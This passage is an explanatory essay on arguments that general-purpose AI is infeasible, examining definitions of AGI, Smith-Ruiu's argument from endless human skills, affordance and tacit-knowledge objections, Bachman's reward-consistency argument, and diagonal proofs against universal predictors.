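# Arguments that general-purpose AI is infeasible, and the replies to them

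## What "general-purpose" and "infeasible" mean in this dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess or sorting mail. Large companies are trying to build it. George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. Other people hold that nobody will ever build it. Part of this dispute is about facts, but much of it is about the words "general" and "infeasible", which people use in different senses.

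A popular form of the sceptical view is that an algorithm can learn any single skill, but no algorithm can master them all. The mathematician David Bachman takes a similar position in *Why AGI is impossible* (2026), arguing that AI will do a growing share of the tasks people do but never all of them. The popular claim can be read in three ways, and an argument that settles one reading can leave the others unsettled.

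A skill is the ability to do a kind of task to a stated standard, such as translating Portuguese contracts into English with few errors. One skill can cover an enormous number of problems. Pocket calculators can solve a near infinite number of them, as *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out, but nobody calls a calculator general. So a single system may be able to do an endless list of tasks, depending on what the tasks have in common.

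A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a trained system, such as a language model with fixed weights. People use "algorithm" for both the procedure and the trained system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes the procedure that generates and trains game-playing networks from the frozen network it outputs after a run on one game. He attributes intelligence to the procedure and calls the network a "skill program".

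Now imagine a laboratory with one training method. It applies the method to millions of chess games and gets a chess program, then to paired English and Portuguese texts and gets a translator, then to chest X-rays with doctors' diagnoses and gets a medical classifier. It has one learning algorithm and three trained systems, and the translator cannot play chess. A second laboratory trains one network that does all three jobs. Whether the first laboratory has built anything general depends on whether one looks at its method or its products. Hence the three readings:

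- Reading A: for every skill there is some algorithm that masters it, possibly a different one each time.
- Reading B: there is one learning algorithm that masters any skill, given training on that skill.
- Reading C: there is one trained system that holds every skill at once.

Reading C implies B, and B implies A. (If one system held every skill, the procedure that produces it would count as mastering whichever skill anyone named.) But A does not imply B, and B does not imply C. Reading A is also very easy to satisfy. If a program for some skill exists, an "algorithm" that ignores its data and prints that program satisfies A for that skill. Chollet similarly complains that AI developers can raise performance on any fixed task by using built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

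The second half of the sceptic's sentence could deny C or deny B. Denying C means that every trained system lacks some skill. Denying B is a much stronger claim, that every learning method has some skill it could never learn, whatever training it got. A person can accept B and deny C without contradiction. Bachman's essay shows how easily these readings can be confused. It denies C on the grounds that models learn from rewards, and that fields such as fine art have no agreed standard of good work from which to build a consistent reward. But that argument applies equally to a system trained only on painting, so for those skills it is an objection to A.

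### Can do, or can learn to do

All three readings contain the word "every" but leave open what it covers. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the term "AGI", sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is capability, which is whether the system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them. The second is scope, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

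A performance definition requires that a system can do the tasks, and a learning definition requires that it can learn to do them. This difference has led at least one critic to change his target. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu first argued in The Hinternet (2025) against a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and then granted there that defenders mean one that could learn to. Roughly, a performance definition needs reading C within its scope and a learning definition needs reading B. The match is only rough because a trained system can also learn. Language models, for example, can pick up a task from material in the prompt with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning.

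The widest scope comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The range is every computable environment, meaning every one that a step-by-step procedure could simulate. An agent π gets the score

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

summed over all these environments μ. V is the reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments weigh most. Legg and Hutter leave limits on time and computing power out on purpose. The result is only a theoretical definition, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes, and does not suit direct tests of real systems.

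Other definitions are based more closely on humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as its standard and tests for it with ten groups of abilities from human psychometrics. It leaves out physical skills and specialised economic know-how. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in a survey of definitions by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models). Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, within the range of tasks that belong to human experience.

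Here is how these fall on the two axes, going by their wording, with the fault that Goldfeder and colleagues find in each.

| Definition | Capability | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Can do | Anything computable | Not feasible |
| Morris and colleagues | Can do | A wide range of tasks, at human level or above | Not feasible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Can do | What a well-educated adult can do mentally | Not consistent |
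| OpenAI's charter | Can do | Most economically valuable work | Not assessable |
| Chollet | Can learn | Tasks within human experience | Not consistent |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Can learn | Anything humans can do, plus useful tasks they cannot | The authors' own proposal |

Some of these placements are arguable. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wrote that what matters is an agent's ability to "learn and adapt" to perform well, which would move their definition towards the learning side. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing new information among their ten abilities, so their performance definition includes some learning.

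Goldfeder and colleagues judge each definition in their table by three criteria. A definition is feasible if its goal is possible in theory, consistent if what it claims is general really is general, and assessable if there is a clear way to measure progress. They fault seven entries, four as inconsistent, two as infeasible and one as impossible to assess, and note that some fail in more than one way. (OpenAI's wording appears twice, once under the name of Morris and colleagues, with a different verdict each time.) The "inconsistent" verdict concerns the use of the word "general". They think human beings are specialists, which LeCun and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have argued about in public, so they would not call a machine general if its standard is human abilities. Even if they are right, that is no reason to think that such a machine cannot exist.

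Infeasibility is the charge that matters for this dispute, and it is narrower than the paper's reputation might suggest. The main argument is that if a finite supply of energy is spread over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This counts against reading C with unlimited scope, but not against reading B, in which a learner spends energy only on the tasks it meets. The verdict on Morris and colleagues looks weak for a similar reason. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), their "Competent" level requires a system to perform as well as the median skilled adult on most human tasks, not on infinitely many.

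The paper instead proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. As a definition based on learning, this is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. The paper measures such a system by how fast it learns, but leaves "useful" undefined, even though it requires that a definition be assessable. It argues that one model is unlikely to be best at everything and favors specialists, such as one for proteins and another for laundry. But people who cite the paper as proof that broad AI is impossible have misread it.

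Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "this system is AGI" has no meaning until someone fixes the tasks, the scoring, the resources and the task distribution, which is a statement of which tasks the system will meet and how often. Breadth then becomes a probability:

P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

With θ as the pass mark and δ = 0.1, the system must pass at least nine tasks in ten. Majumdar also proves that a shift in the task distribution can make a system lose this property. The proof moves some of the probability onto a task that the system fails, and it guarantees the loss only if the amount moved is larger than δ, here more than a tenth of all the work. It therefore doesn't support Majumdar's description of the necessary shift as arbitrarily small.

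Majumdar poses a dilemma for anyone who defines AGI as the ability to solve any problem. An unlimited class of problems includes some that no algorithm can solve, but if the class is limited, the definition depends entirely on those limits, and "universal" means only competence in a bounded domain. Defenders can accept the second option without much loss, because the skills that people can learn are a bounded domain, and a machine competent in all of them would still be extraordinary.

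### Four senses of "infeasible"

In the strictest sense, a thing is infeasible when its description contradicts itself. No chess program, however well engineered, can win every game against every opponent, because it would have to beat a copy of itself that also always wins. Diagonal arguments about learning are meant to show that reading B is infeasible in this sense when its scope is all computable patterns. They construct, for any given learner, a pattern that it gets wrong.

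Other goals are free of contradiction but not computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure that always finishes can achieve them. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Majumdar uses it to argue against the universal problem solver. The argument does not apply if "general-purpose" means able to do "anything humans can do", unless people do something uncomputable. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), defend a related claim, that a builder of AGI would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If they are right, the computer would have nothing suitable to run.

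A problem is intractable when a procedure for solving it exists but the computing resources it needs grow too fast with the size of the problem. A method that checks every combination of n yes-or-no choices, for example, has to check about a million combinations for 20 choices and about 10^30 for 100. Doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more choice in the same time. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, is referring to this sort of obstacle when she tells ScienceBlog that possibility in principle "isn't enough to make it actually doable". Results of this type usually concern the worst case, and many problems that are intractable in the worst case have many easy instances. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point about planning, which is intractable in general although people and machines do it every day.

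Lastly, a system may be infeasible because it needs more energy, data, time or money than anyone has. This is the weakest sense, and the only one in which a system can become feasible later, as chips get cheaper and power stations get built. The energy argument above belongs here if the number of tasks is finite, since no budget would be enough for infinitely many.

### What each side needs

Defenders of general AI argue that the human brain is already a general learner. It is finite, runs on a modest energy supply, and can learn chess, Portuguese or radiology depending on the person's life. They add that brains are physical systems and that physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith set out this argument in order to attack it. Defenders also point to current AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that AGI arrived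 with language models, because a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests, whereas a calculator is superhuman but narrow.

The first of these points supports reading B when its scope is the skills that people can learn, but not reading C, because no single person plays chess like a grandmaster, interprets at the United Nations and reads X-rays. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their standard is one educated adult, not all educated adults combined, and the survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) warns against taking AGI to mean an omniscient machine. The argument from physics, if it works, shows that a suitable program exists, but not that training would find it or what the training would cost, so it leaves the last two senses of "infeasible" open. Only the breadth of current systems bears directly on reading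 C, and only for the skills that somebody has tested.

So to show that AGI is infeasible on a learning definition, a critic has to refute reading B for skills that people actually acquire. The objection that human skills have no end applies to reading C and does not settle B. Refuting a company that announces AGI on a performance definition is easier, because the critic only needs to find things the system cannot do. The number needed depends on the definition. One missing skill refutes a claim to do everything, but not a claim based on OpenAI's charter, which uses the word "most".

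## The argument that human skills are too many and too various for any machine

Smith-Ruiu's case against AGI in The Hinternet starts with Karakalpak, a language that about 870,000 people speak, mostly in one province of Uzbekistan. In March 2025 ChatGPT helped him well with Russian and Latin sentences but failed with Karakalpak, sometimes giving him Turkish instead. ChatGPT had also defined AGI for him as a system that can perform "any intellectual task that a human can do". People speak Karakalpak, so a system that can't is not AGI by that definition.

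He doesn't rest his case on this gap, because he expects AI to close it by 2027. He picks a smaller target. Karakalpak shades into its neighbours, and there could easily be a village whose people speak something that nobody has classed as Karakalpak or as anything else. They get by without a name for it. Smith-Ruiu does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. Speaking that village's variety is an intellectual task that human beings can do.
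2. A task does not become more real because more people do it, or because more people know about it.
3. There are endlessly many such tasks, down to the private languages of households and couples.
4. Each of them needs a further reconfiguration of the machine.
5. So whatever a machine can do, some human task is left over, and anyone who declares the machine "general" is making an arbitrary call about which tasks count.

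Step 2 is meant to keep people from dismissing the village example. Smith-Ruiu thinks the only difference between not knowing Russian and not knowing the village's speech is political, since Russian has had an empire and centuries of standardization behind it. He even denies that "French" or "Russian" is a definite thing that a machine could know or fail to know, and says that dictionaries, spelling reforms and graded term papers make it seem like one.

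He also anticipates the reply to step 4 that engineers could quickly reconfigure the AI for the village. He answers that there would always be infinitely many more such reconfigurations to make. He adds that, if the reply worked, an AI that knows only English would already be AGI, because engineers could reconfigure it for Chinese.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because "reconfigure" covers very different things. To teach Russian to an English-only model, engineers would have to collect an enormous amount of Russian text and train the model on it. To teach the village's speech to a model that already handles Karakalpak and Kazakh, a villager might only have to talk to it for a while. If the system adjusts by itself, from the sort of experience a newcomer to the village would get, then it is simply learning. One can call that system general without calling the English-only one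 general. Smith-Ruiu's own remark about dialects running into each other makes step 4 harder to defend, since a learner who knows the neighbouring varieties already knows most of the village's grammar.

The argument also doesn't justify the word "arbitrary" in step 5. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. And a definition can select tasks by something other than how real they are, as OpenAI's charter does with economic value. Smith-Ruiu would rightly call that a political choice, but a political objection to a definition is not evidence that nobody can build what it describes.

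### The village, the healer and the twins

Smith-Ruiu's examples each present a different obstacle for a machine, so they are better considered separately, although he treats them as instances of one problem.

A system that learns from documents cannot learn the village dialect because nobody has written it down. A professor from Paris cannot speak the dialect either. Smith-Ruiu observes that a way of speaking tends to get a name at about the time people start using it for contracts and the minutes of meetings, which is also when it starts to leave text that AI companies can use. A linguist with a recorder could collect the missing data in a season.

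Smith-Ruiu's follow-up essay in The Hinternet describes a medicine man in the mountains of inland Madagascar who administers potions in complete secrecy. The obstacle here is access, since a patient observer could learn the ritual but the healer keeps out all strangers, human or machine. He might accept a human apprentice and never a machine, but that would reflect whom he trusts and would not be evidence about what a machine can learn once someone shows it.

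Smith-Ruiu comes close to granting this himself. He describes one scenario in which AGI would be possible, where universal surveillance with neural implants lets AI know the rules of every private game as soon as the players do. He thinks this would be the worst outcome of all. But if enough surveillance would make AGI possible, then machines can learn the private games, and privacy is the only obstacle.

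Smith-Ruiu's twins are a harder case. Two five-year-old brothers, riding through the countryside with their mother, start calling cows "bows", to rhyme with "cow". They enjoy the look on her face, so they keep going. Smith-Ruiu adds a couple in bed who say "cleepy" for "sleepy". A very short program could swap the first sound of any word, but the boys are playing with their mother, not trying to get a word right. Smith-Ruiu thinks most language is like this. He suspects that speech grew out of grooming, as a way for primates to reassure each other at a distance, and that carrying information was a late and specialised use of it.

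A skill, in the sense used so far, needs a standard of success, and it is hard to say what the standard is in the car. If it is the look on the mother's face, the boys succeed largely because they are her sons. A neighbour's child who said "bow" would not get the same look, however much he practised. So if failing at this disqualifies a machine from being general, it disqualifies every other human being too. A commenter on The Hinternet, nonrenormalizer, notes that people already seem to have this kind of exchange with chatbots, so a person and a chatbot could perhaps develop a private shorthand. This would not settle whether the chatbot felt anything.

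### "A human", and "could learn"

Another reader, Ethan McCoy Rogers, disputes Smith-Ruiu's reading of "a human" in the definition. Smith-Ruiu takes it to mean any human, so that the machine must do whatever anybody can do. Rogers takes it to mean one particular person with a certain level of education and competence. He argues that a machine would still be revolutionary if it spoke only standard American English but could do everything such a person can do, perhaps including learning obscure languages from textbooks and videos. He calls a machine that speaks all actual and possible languages a straw man.

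Smith-Ruiu replies by asking whether this person will be chosen at random, and what happens if the person chosen speaks only Karakalpak. Rogers guesses that market demand would decide, and that a mid-level office worker who speaks English or Mandarin is a likely choice. Smith-Ruiu is appalled that investors would get to define what human beings do, and the two end up agreeing on this.

But a better answer than Rogers's to the question about random choice is that it doesn't matter much whom we pick. A villager who speaks only Karakalpak is as good an example of general intelligence as an accountant in Ohio, and a machine with her range, including her ability to pick up new things, would be remarkable. Whoever we pick can do only a finite number of things, so the endlessness of human tasks taken together is beside the point. The same thread contains a reply that a reader got from ChatGPT, about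 a machine that solves quantum gravity but fails to be AGI because it cannot juggle knives while reciting Virgil in Latin, a standard that no single human being meets.

Smith-Ruiu's follow-up concedes more than his replies in the comments, because it accepts that defenders define general-purpose AI by its ability to learn. A system would not have to know Karakalpak beforehand, but on meeting the language it would have to work out the sounds and grammar, make educated guesses about the syntax, and learn to converse, as a human linguist might. Researchers have begun to test language models on rare languages in roughly this way. Smith-Ruiu extends the concession to the bedroom languages and the healer's ritual. His original argument doesn't count against a machine of this kind, and he doesn't claim that it does.

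He asks instead why defenders don't state the definition clearly, and he blames ideology. In his view, they slide from "could" to "can" and count under "can" only what office workers in rich countries do, so their picture of humanity includes the man who fills in Excel files but not the healer. People who accept that picture will conclude that machines have overtaken them. This may well describe some of the talk about AGI, but it is a charge about motives, and some defenders don't equivocate. OpenAI's charter, for example, plainly uses a performance definition. The equivocation does damage when a company announces AGI because of what a model can do and then answers critics by talking about what it could learn.

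Smith-Ruiu also admits that although his definition said "intellectual task", partway through the first essay he began to write as if it had said "task", which is how the twins got in. He then goes further, writing that human beings do not wish to perform intellectual tasks, but to make a name for themselves or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. His example is Aaryan Shukla, a boy who had just won a world competition for speed-adding four-digit numbers and was overflowing with nerves and joy. This is persuasive as a remark about why people do things, but the example also shows that the performance doesn't require the motive, because a calculator gets the same sums right without any nerves or joy. Smith-Ruiu says he is worried that people underestimate what humans do, not that they overestimate machines.

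One commenter, Shawn Ruby, did not accept the learning definition and insisted that a machine could not learn the village's speech, because somebody would have to retrain it. Rogers answered that this would show only that today's language models are not AGI. Another reader pointed out that people need training data too, in the form of books, lectures and conversations. A commenter on the follow-up in The Hinternet noted that it begs the question to declare that AI can never learn a new language, since general learning is what AGI's builders are trying to achieve.

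### From "endless" to "unlearnable"

A finite set of rules can cover infinitely many cases, so the popular version of the argument is wrong to conclude that no algorithm can master all human skills just because they are endless. A child who learns the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying can add any two whole numbers, and there are infinitely many of those. Grammar works in a similar way. A grammar with only the sentence "the cow slept" and a rule that allows "Mary said that" in front of any sentence yields infinitely many sentences, because the rule applies to its own results.

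A sceptic can answer that sums are all one skill. That is fair, and it shows where the disagreement lies. What matters is how much of each new skill a learner already has from the old ones. To make this more exact, let K(T) be the length of the shortest program that performs a task T, and let K(T | S) be the length of the shortest program that performs T when it can call on everything a system S has already learned. A new task is closely related to the old ones if

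K(T | S) is much smaller than K(T)

and unrelated to them if the two are about equal. For a new sum, K(T | S) is almost nothing. For the village's speech it is roughly a list of the ways in which the village differs from its neighbours, and for the twins' game it is one line. (No general procedure can calculate K, so this clarifies the claim without giving anyone a way to measure it. And a short program can still be hard to find.)

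The sceptic therefore needs the further premise that people have an endless supply of skills unrelated to what a system has learned, however much it has learned. Neither the village nor the twins support this. Both examples are small variations on a language, which is why Smith-Ruiu can explain each to his readers in a sentence.

Even if the premise is true, it counts only against reading C, not reading B, because a skill with no structure may still be learnable. A telephone directory has hardly any structure, yet a patient person can memorise pages of it. A critic of B needs a skill that people acquire and no machine could, and several critics think they have found one.

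### The engine block and the coconut

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and his co-authors Jaeger and Kauffman argue from improvisation in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, for example. People find new affordances all the time. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it there.

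Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block, which is meant to drive a car but could also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles, or something hard to crack a coconut on. They say that the number of its uses is indefinite. It may not be infinite, but nobody can list all the uses in advance, and no use follows logically from another. For example, you can't infer from the block's use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts, because a paperweight does not need sharp corners.

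In their view, an algorithm works with the objects, properties and operations that its program defines, which they call its ontology. It can combine these in new ways but can't add to them. They compare this with LEGO. A fixed set of bricks allows a vast number of constructions, even an unbounded number if the bricks keep coming, but they all have to follow the way the bricks click together. They liken human creativity to building with tape and a cutter as well, which let the bricks take any shape and join anywhere, so there is no longer a well-defined list of parts to combine.

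Roli and colleagues start from a much better premise than Smith-Ruiu does. They accept that a machine can cope with endless combinations of familiar parts, as in addition, but deny that it can cope when a new skill needs a part it was never given. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only the engine block it has been using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no reason to treat this discovery as more useful than the discovery that the block can move to the left. If the solution takes several steps, the early ones bring no visible improvement, so the robot has no gradient to follow and depends on luck.

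One problem with this argument is that the uses of the engine block all follow from common facts about weight, hardness and shape, even though they don't follow from one another. Roli and colleagues themselves say that to deduce the coconut trick, a program would need to know that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. General facts like these apply to thousands of other objects, and a person who had never seen anyone open a coconut on an engine block would rely on much the same knowledge. So the lack of a list of uses does not show that the uses share too little structure to learn.

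In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a self-described novice asks why anybody would need to write such a list for a system that learns. Roli and colleagues anticipate the question. They argue that a deep-learning system also has an implicit ontology, which comes from the algorithm, the choice of variables and the score its designers tell it to maximise. They add that its surprising behaviour is still deducible, even if no human could deduce it. Both points are correct, but they prove less than Roli and colleagues want. The "ontology" of a robot that takes in camera images and puts out motor commands already covers every picture it could see and every movement it could make, including the one that breaks the coconut. Similarly, English novels are all combinations of a few dozen characters, and nobody thinks the alphabet limits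 what a novel can be about.

Robots also do not have to rely on luck. Robotics researchers have used affordances for years as an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that steers a learner towards some generalizations over others. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021) surveys systems that represent an affordance as a relation between objects, actions and effects, so that what a robot learns in one task helps with another. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) sets out a theory in which an agent infers from its limited senses what it could do and then picks the action with the highest predicted utility. An agent that can predict what happens when a shell hits a sharp corner can compare plans before it moves. These systems are a long way from a robot that improvises as well as a handyman, but that shortfall is not enough to establish Roli and colleagues'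 claim that such a robot is impossible.

Roli and colleagues' deeper claim is that organisms have goals and algorithms don't. Organisms build and maintain themselves, so things can be good or bad for them, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists self-manufacture among the basic differences between living and algorithmic systems. In *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), an interview for the podcast Brain Inspired, he still said the difference was the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. Part of the original case is weak. Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's outputs depend only on its inputs and not on its internal history, but a commenter on LessWrong replies that a language model has gigabytes of internal history in its trained weights. The point about self-maintenance is harder to dismiss, since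 no one thinks a language model has to keep itself alive.

Even so, the robot with the coconuts already had its goal. A hired worker can learn a trade that somebody else chose for her, and a machine without goals of its own could do the same. The lack of such goals rules out AGI only if the definition requires a system to set its own goals, as does the one Roli and colleagues borrow from the AI researcher Herbert Roitblat. They say that a machine that chose its own goals would not be aligned with human interests and would seem to defeat the purpose of building AI. They also allow that algorithms may yet produce systems with "quite impressive and general abilities", and that modellers can always extend a formal model to include a new behaviour, although they will never finish extending it. The reply to Smith-Ruiu's point about endless reconfigurations applies here too, since a system that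 can extend its own model is learning.

### Tacit knowledge

Peter Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual memory, thinks the barrier is knowledge that people have but cannot state, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Denning devotes a chapter of *Turing's Mistake* (2027) to "the AGI illusion". The main argument, which his publisher sets out in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, is that a computer can process something only after someone has encoded it in a physical form, and that tacit knowledge resists encoding. Denning finds tacit knowledge in five areas: common sense, our daily dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture.

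Denning offers the Cyc project as evidence. Douglas Lenat and his team spent 40 years compiling 25 million common-sense facts, which were still not enough to make expert systems into experts. Denning also describes a virtuoso violinist who plays beautifully but can't tell a pupil how to do it. In 2024 he and B. Scot Rousse applied the idea to language models in Communications of the ACM. They argued that these models work from what people have written, and that people are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and cannot write about it, so it "seems unlikely" that a model could infer it. That is more cautious than the book's publicity, which describes an unbreachable barrier.

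Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in Communications of the ACM three years earlier. We recognise faces without knowing how we do it, so programmers could never write down the rules. Machine learning succeeded at this kind of task once the internet had supplied enough labelled examples. On this view, people's inability to state what they know is a reason to train a machine instead of programming it, and Cyc shows that trying to state everything fails. Kambhampati complains that researchers have become too fond of tacit knowledge and now make machines relearn from data what people could tell them.

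Denning's argument treats knowledge that nobody can put into words as if it left no trace. The violinist can't describe her bowing, but a microphone can record the sound, and cameras and sensors can track the speed and pressure of the bow. Her pupil learns from similar evidence, with corrections and years of practice, and a robot could practise too. Denning answers that a robot without a biological body could not grasp how she feels when she plays. Perhaps it couldn't, but the skill in question is playing well. He also says that neural networks will form their own tacit knowledge, which humans cannot read. If so, machines can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words for them, which the encoding problem was supposed to prevent.

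Self-driving cars have already proved two predictions based on this type of argument wrong. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers would never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that no one can spell out as instructions. Harry Collins, who writes on tacit knowledge, said they would never drive in traffic, because that takes social knowledge. Lowney still believes that Dreyfus and Collins identified something important. He argues that neural networks resemble tacit knowing quite closely, because they combine many small clues into one result, repetition adjusts their connections, and nobody can fully restate what they do as a set of rules.

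Collins has since narrowed his claim. According to Lowney, he accepts that bodily skills and the skills of apprentices could in principle become explicit, and makes an exception only for collective tacit knowledge, which a person gets from living in a society. For example, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, and only the community's standards make that a wrong move. Collins qualifies even this narrower claim with "as yet", and he has set out conditions that would change his mind, including a demanding conversational test of common sense. His position is therefore a forecast that tests can check rather than a claim of impossibility.

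Two of Denning and Rousse's points are sound. First, many people live in circumstances where they can't express themselves, so what they know is missing from the written record and from any model trained on that record. The remedy is the same as for the village dialect. Second, a language model can produce the words of a promise, but people hold its designers responsible if the promise fails. As with the twins, success depends on who is acting. Better training would not give a machine the standing to make a promise, though a change in law or custom might.

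### Fields without an agreed standard

Bachman's objection would apply even if every human performance had been recorded. He divides language model training into pre-training, in which the model picks up patterns from text, images and sound, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for reaching a goal. Rewards teach well only if they are consistent. A model that always gets a reward for 1 + 1 = 2 learns it quickly, but learning is much harder if the reward goes to 2 half the time and 3 the other half. Code either works or doesn't, and a proof is either correct or not, so he expects AI to surpass people at both. He expects it to do well in medicine too, because doctors mostly agree on diagnoses. Design has accepted principles, and AI design tools are already effective. But nobody agrees on what is good in fine art, so the rewards are inconsistent, and the model "essentially learns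 to produce the average".

Suppose two critics mark three paintings out of ten. One gives a stark abstract 9 and an ornate portrait 1, and the other does the reverse. Both give a pleasant landscape 6. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so a system that learns from average marks will produce pleasant landscapes, which neither critic much admires. This closely resembles the mediocrity people complain of in AI writing. Bachman thinks that hiring people to rate the output can lift it from a C to a B, but that an A+ will be very hard to reach.

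But the trouble here comes from averaging the critics' marks, which a developer can avoid. Each critic's marks are consistent, so a system that is told which critic it is painting for can earn a 9 from both. Members of a profession, or its rival schools, can disagree with each other and still have steady tastes that a system could learn. Art that changes people's taste is a harder problem, because the first critics to see it may mark it down. No reward based on existing opinion will lead a system to make such art. It won't lead a human painter to make it either, yet human painters have done so.

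The absence of a standard also undermines Bachman's prediction that AI will always struggle to make fine art at a human level. Testing this prediction requires some standard for comparing the machine's paintings with people's, even if it is only which picture visitors prefer when they don't know who made it. A reader of The Hinternet proposes blind listening tests of this kind for music. Any such standard could also serve as a reward in training. If there is no standard, nothing can count as falling short of human level, so fine art is not a skill that a machine could lack.

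Bachman writes that reaching an A+ is difficult "with current training paradigms", which leaves room for better ones. He also proposes a narrower definition of AGI that covers only tasks where professionals agree about what good and bad performance look like. On that definition, his argument from inconsistent rewards gives no reason to think AGI impossible. A week earlier, he had written that he believed AGI was possible, defining it more broadly as the ability to do anything a human might do at a computer terminal.

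## The proof that every learning algorithm fails on some pattern

Smith-Ruiu, Denning and the other critics looked for particular human skills that no machine could learn. Mathematicians have a more systematic method, called a diagonal argument. Given the program of any learning algorithm, they can construct a pattern that the algorithm will never learn. Some writers think this proves that AGI is impossible.

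### How to construct the pattern

A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and guesses each symbol before it appears. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. This setup also covers text, pictures and sound, because computers store them as 0s and 1s. A predictor is computable if a program can work out each guess and always finishes. A sequence is computable if a program can print it without end.

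Now take any computable predictor and construct a sequence as follows.

1. Run the predictor before it has seen anything, and make the first symbol the opposite of its guess.
2. Show the predictor that symbol, and make the next symbol the opposite of its new guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

If p(x₁…xₙ) is the predictor's guess after n symbols, the rule is

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ)

The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps form a program that prints it, using the predictor's own program as a subroutine. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

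Suppose the predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 on a tie. At the start there is a tie, so it guesses 0 and the first symbol is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. That makes another tie, so the same two steps repeat. The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor is wrong every time.

A child would spot this pattern. A predictor that guesses 1 at the start and then always guesses the opposite of the last symbol would also predict it correctly. But this alternating predictor fails on the sequence 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which the majority predictor gets right from the beginning. A combined predictor that always follows whichever of the two has the better record learns both sequences, but the same construction produces a sequence on which it fails too.

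| Predictor | Rule | Sequence it always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Guess the more common symbol so far, and 0 on a tie | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Alternating | Guess the opposite of the last symbol, and 1 at the start | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
| Combined | Follow whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes, and the majority predictor on a tie | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … |

After two 1s, the last sequence alternates in blocks of three. It would be easy to write a predictor that also learns this pattern, and just as easy to construct a sequence that defeats it.

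Random guessing does not help. If a predictor gives probabilities, the construction uses whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than tossing a coin.

For computable patterns, reading A holds as trivially as it does for skills, because a predictor can simply contain the program that prints the sequence. Reading B fails because every predictor has a computable sequence that it never learns, and reading C fails with it. A machine that can learn every computable pattern is therefore infeasible in the strictest of the four senses.

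### Putnam, Gold and Legg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to find a formula for how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. Putnam held that an adequate formula should eventually predict any computable pattern correctly, and that it should be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it. The diagonal argument shows that no formula can meet both conditions. Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

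Carnap replied that the formula did not need to detect every pattern. Putnam's example was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red, which Carnap said "no physicist would seriously consider". He was content with laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam insisted that scientists could discover the prime-number law if it were true. The dispute over AGI also depends largely on which patterns a general learner has to detect.

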